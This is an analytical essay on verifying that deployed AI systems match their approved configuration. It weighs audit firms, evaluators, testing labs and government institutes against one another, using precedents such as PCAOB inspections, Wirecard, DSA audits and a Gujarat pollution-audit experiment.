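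OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security standards, already has a stricter rule. It requires an authorised party to sign the weights, tokenizer, configuration, adapters and safety models. The company must verify the signatures when it approves a deployment and again when the files load, and must block any file that fails (*C03 モデルライフサイクル管理と変更管理 (Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control)*, Japanese translation). Signatures alone can't rule out an old version or later quantisation, so a firm could add its own criteria that the hashes match the baseline and that re-run requests match within the tolerance. The AICPA lets firms add criteria to a SOC 2 examination, so they could do this before the revision.

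### Who should run the monitoring

Even a half-yearly audit leaves long gaps, so a company may want its auditor to monitor the system continuously. EY lists ongoing monitoring of AI systems among its assurance services, and KPMG has announced services that monitor agents' behaviour and test controls, according to Accounting Today's *Tech news*.

This causes a problem if the firm also gives an opinion on the same system. Suppose it runs the parcel company's nightly hash check and forgets to remove last year's hash from the approved list. One server runs last year's weights from February to April and passes the check every night. In July, the firm must decide whether the system matched its baseline, and much of its evidence is its own clean results. If it finds the error, it has to report its own mistake and may have to compensate the client.

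A firm that reviews the results of a check it designed faces what accountants call a self-review threat. This matters even when the firm is honest, because people who made a wrong assumption in designing the check can easily make it again when reviewing the results. The AICPA's ethics rules bar a firm from auditing a client while also doing monitoring that is built into the client's daily operations. The firm may generally do separate evaluations from time to time, as long as the client's managers remain responsible for the controls.

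One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if the firm switched off its tool. If the parcel company could no longer detect a wrong model, the firm has been running the company's control. If the company has its own way to detect one, and the firm uses the tool only to gather evidence for its audit opinion, the firm can reasonably use it every day.

AIUC recommends separating the people who run an AI system, the people who challenge their decisions, and the internal auditors who test whether the controls work. Outside assessors come in where the company lacks independence, expertise or access to evidence. The parcel company could divide the work like this:

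- The product team runs the nightly hash check and fixes any mismatch.
- A separate risk team approves changes to the list of hashes and decides when an alarm is closed.
- Internal audit tests whether the alarms work and whether staff respond.
- The outside firm plants a wrong file without warning the product team, re-runs its own sample of requests, and signs the conclusion.

If the outside firm's tool finds a mismatch, the firm should tell the company immediately, because customers may be getting wrong answers. It should also record that the company's own check missed the problem. Otherwise the company could come to depend on the auditor's tool and neglect its own checks. A company too small to have all these teams could pay one firm to do the monitoring and another to audit that monitoring.

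AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. AIUC also discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence. An accounting firm working on the joint certification should therefore repeat some of AIUC's tests before relying on the results.

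## Whether financial audit firms are the right institutions

Accounting firms are reasonable candidates for this work. They have staff in most countries, written standards for collecting evidence, and rules on independence from clients. Investors can sometimes sue them over a bad audit opinion, and in the US the PCAOB inspects their audits of listed companies.

Audit firms' size is an advantage. The four largest (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four) employ about 1.5 million people. When the EU began to require yearly audits of large online platforms, three of these firms carried out 17 of the first 19. But only a small share of their employees could do a configuration audit, which requires loading a model's weights, re-running logged requests and interpreting the differences.

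The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of listed companies and brokerage firms, not SOC 2 reports or AI assurance. It would therefore not inspect a Big Four firm's opinion on an AI system, though the firm's name might lead readers to assume that it does.

### Inspection results for financial audits

The PCAOB's most serious type of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook) reports that inspectors found such deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 rates were 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

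Smaller firms and specialised audits have a poor record too. The PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 39% across all inspected firms in 2024, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)).

These figures don't mean that a third of company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG, which lists eight deficient audits out of 64, that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts contain a material error. The inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own association, credits the firms with meaningful progress.

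The progress may not be as large as it looks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the firms may have persuaded the board or the Commission to drop some findings, but says this is speculation, because the law keeps draft reports and the firms' objections secret.

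Enforcement weakened over the same period. BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025 as SEC and PCAOB Leadership Shifts* reports that penalties against auditors fell 66% in 2025, to $17.9 million. The PCAOB imposed 98% of its 2025 penalties before its chair resigned in July.

Even if the 8% is accurate, about one in 12 of the inspected Big Four opinions lacked enough evidence, despite financial auditing's detailed standards and yearly inspections. AI configuration audits have neither yet, so a higher rate seems likely at first.

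### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. It had claimed that trustees were holding the money in Asian bank accounts. EY had approved the company's financial statements for about ten years.

An auditor normally confirms cash by writing to the bank and getting a reply directly. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not done this with a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. The fraud was exposed when EY sought confirmation for the 2019 accounts and two banks in the Philippines said the documents were false. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two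 years.

A configuration auditor could easily make the same mistake. If the parcel company's engineer emails a list of hashes and they all match the baseline, the auditor has only a document about the weights, as EY had documents about the cash. The equivalent of writing to the bank is to compute the hashes on a separate computer, get the approved hashes from the testing laboratory, and ask the cloud provider directly which machines the company rents.

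Accountants already had a standard method for this in the Wirecard case, and it worked when EY used it. EY failed by accepting a weaker substitute from its client for years, and an engineer who wanted to keep a client could do the same.

### SOC 2 reports that look alike

A SOC 2 audit is closer to AI auditing than a financial audit is, because it already covers technology companies' controls. But the AICPA has become worried about the quality of SOC 2 audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes firms that rely too heavily on compliance software, which collects a client's evidence and helps prepare the report. In some cases, reports for different clients could have the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

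Accounting firms check one another's SOC 2 work through peer review. The AICPA now warns that checking a single file is often not enough, since a copied report may look good until the reviewer sees the firm's other reports. When the risk seems high, reviewers may select about five reports by different partners and compare them. If the work isn't tailored to each client, the reviewer will probably conclude that it doesn't meet professional standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures.

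The most serious accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In *Delve* (March 2026), the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged that the company invented evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks. According to *The Delve Whistleblower Files*, on the business blog DevelopmentCorporate, Delve denied fabricating reports, and a Delve employee later gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

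The allegations are unproven, but the AICPA's guidance is good evidence of a wider problem. Configuration auditors would be tempted to take a similar shortcut, because software can compare thousands of hashes and draft the report automatically. Using the same tolerance and a sample of 59 changes for every client would be equivalent to copying a SOC 2 report.

### Audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act

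The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest precedent. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. In the first round, published in late 2024, EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the 19 services. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Many of the large firms already did business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

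The auditors did find violations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions on individual duties in the first two rounds:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Still, 19 of the 23 services in the second round got a negative overall opinion. The duty they failed most often was to notify people promptly of the decision on content they had reported and tell them how to challenge it. The auditor's conclusion on this duty was negative in 43% of the reports.

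Auditors were much less useful on vague duties, such as assessing a platform's risks to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process. This is mildly encouraging for configuration audits, which are specific as long as the baseline is precise.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) mainly criticizes auditors for avoiding interpretation of the law. EY's contract with Meta let Meta define ambiguous terms, so when the law required Facebook to act in a "timely" way, EY used Facebook's own definition, 72 hours. An AI company would have the same advantage if it set its own tolerance for differences between the approved and deployed systems.

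Holznagel also found little sign of large-scale testing. For one duty, EY described inspecting a notice submitted through Facebook's reporting tool and confirming that Facebook had sent a receipt. EY didn't say in the report whether it tried different kinds of notices or accounts.

The treatment of algorithms is the most worrying part for AI. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance on how the platform's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. EY did read the documentation and code of YouTube's recommendation system, and confirmed that its main factors matched those on YouTube's public page. This small configuration check compared a description with code, but did not establish which code was serving users.

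### What happened when X changed its auditor

Liability should make auditors careful, but it can also lead them to withhold conclusions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members that they should often give no conclusion on a duty if the European Commission was already investigating the platform over it. The group's stated reason was that the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that permits these omissions, which occur where an independent opinion would be most useful.

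FTI ignored that advice when it audited X and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on the management of risks to society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation and no negative conclusion on any other duty. Albert adds that, in an unrelated case, the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years.

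The law let X replace its most critical auditor within a year, and every other audit firm could see that. The evidence doesn't prove that X chose BDO for its leniency, or that consultants are stricter than accountants. Holznagel notes that X may have been less compliant than the other platforms.

FTI has remained critical of another client, Pornhub. In the third round, it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to check every visitor's age (Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). An honest audit can expose a violation like this one, but someone with legal power has to make the company stop.

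These audits will soon cover a leading AI product. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function each month, according to Search Engine Journal.

Platforms must assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. ChatGPT's auditor may therefore need to establish when each new model went live and whether the assessment came first. In the first round of audits, at least three auditors faced a similar question about new features at AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search. They recommended clearer internal policies but did not decide whether any particular launch had needed an assessment.

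### Selling AI and auditing it

The four large audit firms also earn money from AI by advising companies on how to adopt it. PwC agreed in May 2024 to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would give more than 470,000 employees access to Claude.

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from auditing a developer and $50 million from helping businesses install that developer's models. A negative opinion could damage the larger business even if the developer never complained. Independence rules handle some conflicts well, such as owning a client's shares or auditing controls the firm designed. It is less clear whether Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer would cover a resale agreement.

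Conflicts of interest also limit which firms can audit a developer. If one Big Four firm resells the developer's models and another designed the developer's change controls, only two are left, and both may be competing for consulting work from the same developer.

Audit firms can fix their shortage of technical skills more easily than their conflicts of interest, because they can hire engineers. But AI developers pay engineers very well, and an audit firm has little reason to outbid them if its reports can exclude the algorithms. Clients and regulators could change this by refusing to accept reports that exclude them.

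### Other organisations that could do the work

Several other kinds of organisation could verify deployed AI systems instead of accounting firms. METR, a non-profit research organisation, tests what frontier models can do. Security assessors such as Schellman already check access controls and logs for technology companies. Testing laboratories examine gambling and voting machines against fixed standards, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release.

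| Organisation | Skill | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four firm | Strong on records and sampling, weaker on models | Used to handling confidential records; seldom sees weights | Formal rules, but the client chooses and pays, and may buy consulting | Very large, with few model engineers |
| METR and similar evaluators | Strong on models, less practised at auditing company records | Depends on what the developer grants | METR relies mainly on donations, but needs developers' cooperation | Small |
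| Security assessor | Strong on logs, permissions and change control | Set by contract | The client chooses and pays | Medium |
| Testing laboratory | Strong on hashes and repeatable tests, less used to systems that change weekly | Receives the product for approval; may not see it in use | The client often pays, but a regulator can withdraw its licence | Medium, with little frontier AI work |
| Government institute | Strong on models | Voluntary, unless a law requires it | No fee from the developer, but exposed to politics | Small |
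| Mixed team | Can cover everything if the members check each other's work | Set by contract or law | Only as good as the most conflicted member | Limited by the number of engineers |

The ratings are rough, because nobody has had these organisations audit the same AI system and compared what they found.

The best choice depends on whom the auditor is checking. The US and Europe have perhaps ten leading AI developers. A few dozen specialists could audit them, so the Big Four's size hardly matters for them. Thousands of companies like the parcel company may also need an audit, and no research organisation could handle that many. Most of these companies have simpler systems, which an accounting firm or security assessor with a few engineers could probably audit.

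For a leading developer, a mixed team of auditors and engineers seems best, if the engineers can block the report. If the engineers are subcontractors whose objections the signing partner can overrule, the firm can ignore their expertise. Brundage and colleagues also suggest subcontracting or using groups of organisations when no single auditor has all the expertise.

Many people who write about this question have a commercial interest in the answer. Desai, whose company competes for this work, argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified for every part of the work, and that very expensive audits would exclude smaller developers. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both may be right, but stricter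 entry rules would also protect established firms from new competitors. The interest isn't always commercial. Brundage and colleagues propose a large expansion of AI auditing, and their coauthors include staff of METR, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions.

### An experiment with auditors' pay

The company under audit chooses most of these organisations, which is a weakness. The best evidence about changing this comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Each plant had to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year.

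The existing system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a different system:

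- A random draw decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

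Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest people.

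Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and now had more reliable reports.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would do less good if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

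Repeating some of an auditor's checks would work even better for AI than for factory pollution. Pollution can change in the days between two visits, so an honest auditor and an honest checker may get different readings. Hashing a stored file again or re-running a logged request should give the same result, at least on the same chips and software. If an auditor invented ten results and a second team repeated a random fifth of the auditor's checks, the team would have about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the invented ones.

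### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

A similar scheme for AI could charge every large developer a levy and use the money to pay auditors whom a regulator assigns. With ten developers and $1 million per audit, the fund would need $10 million a year, plus up to $2 million to have a second team repeat a fifth of the work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, along with standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

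A random draw could send an unqualified firm, or a competitor's business partner, to inspect a developer's weights. The regulator could avoid this by drawing only from firms it has approved and letting the developer object to a specific conflict of interest. Gujarat's draw also included only certified auditors, and each was assigned work in proportion to its capacity. If only two or three firms were suitable, though, the draw would hardly be random.

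A fixed fee could also be set too low, and auditors would then cut corners, as they did in Gujarat's open market. A generous fee may give them little reason to work efficiently. AI systems vary more than textile plants, so the regulator would probably have to approve a budget for each audit, and to do that it would need to understand the work.

Evidence from small and medium-sized Indian factories may also not apply to global audit firms with reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. The X case suggests that choosing one's auditor matters among large firms too, but it is a single case without a control group.

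A milder reform would let the developer choose its auditor but not dismiss it for three years, except for a published reason that a regulator accepts. This would have kept FTI at X. It would not stop a developer from picking a lenient firm at the start. Compulsory changes of auditor don't solve that either, because under Gujarat's three-year limit the plant also chose the replacement.

### An overseer for AI auditors

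Somebody has to check the auditors' work, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality.

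The PCAOB's recent history is the obvious argument against copying it. A new administration changed most of its board and cut its budget within about a year, and outsiders can't tell whether the better inspection results came from the inspectors' work or from politics. An AI overseer could guard against these problems if it were funded by a levy set in law and disclosed more. If it published how many draft findings it dropped each year, and why, outsiders could much more easily interpret a sudden fall in deficiencies.

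Another objection is that an overseer needs standards to enforce, and frontier AI has few. Writing them too early could tie auditors to methods that soon become outdated. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but a much smaller one for checking which model is running. The overseer could start with the narrower task and require results, such as detecting an 8-bit copy of the approved model that handles 1% of requests, without prescribing the method.

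The overseer could then test auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This would be awkward in a factory but easy with AI. The overseer could set up practice services, some with the approved weights and others with a quantised copy, a missing filter or an altered prompt, and have each auditor examine them without knowing which was which. An auditor who normally catches half of such changes would catch all ten in a ten-change test only about once in 1,000 tries. The same test would work for accountants, security assessors and research organisations, and would give the first direct comparison of their skill.
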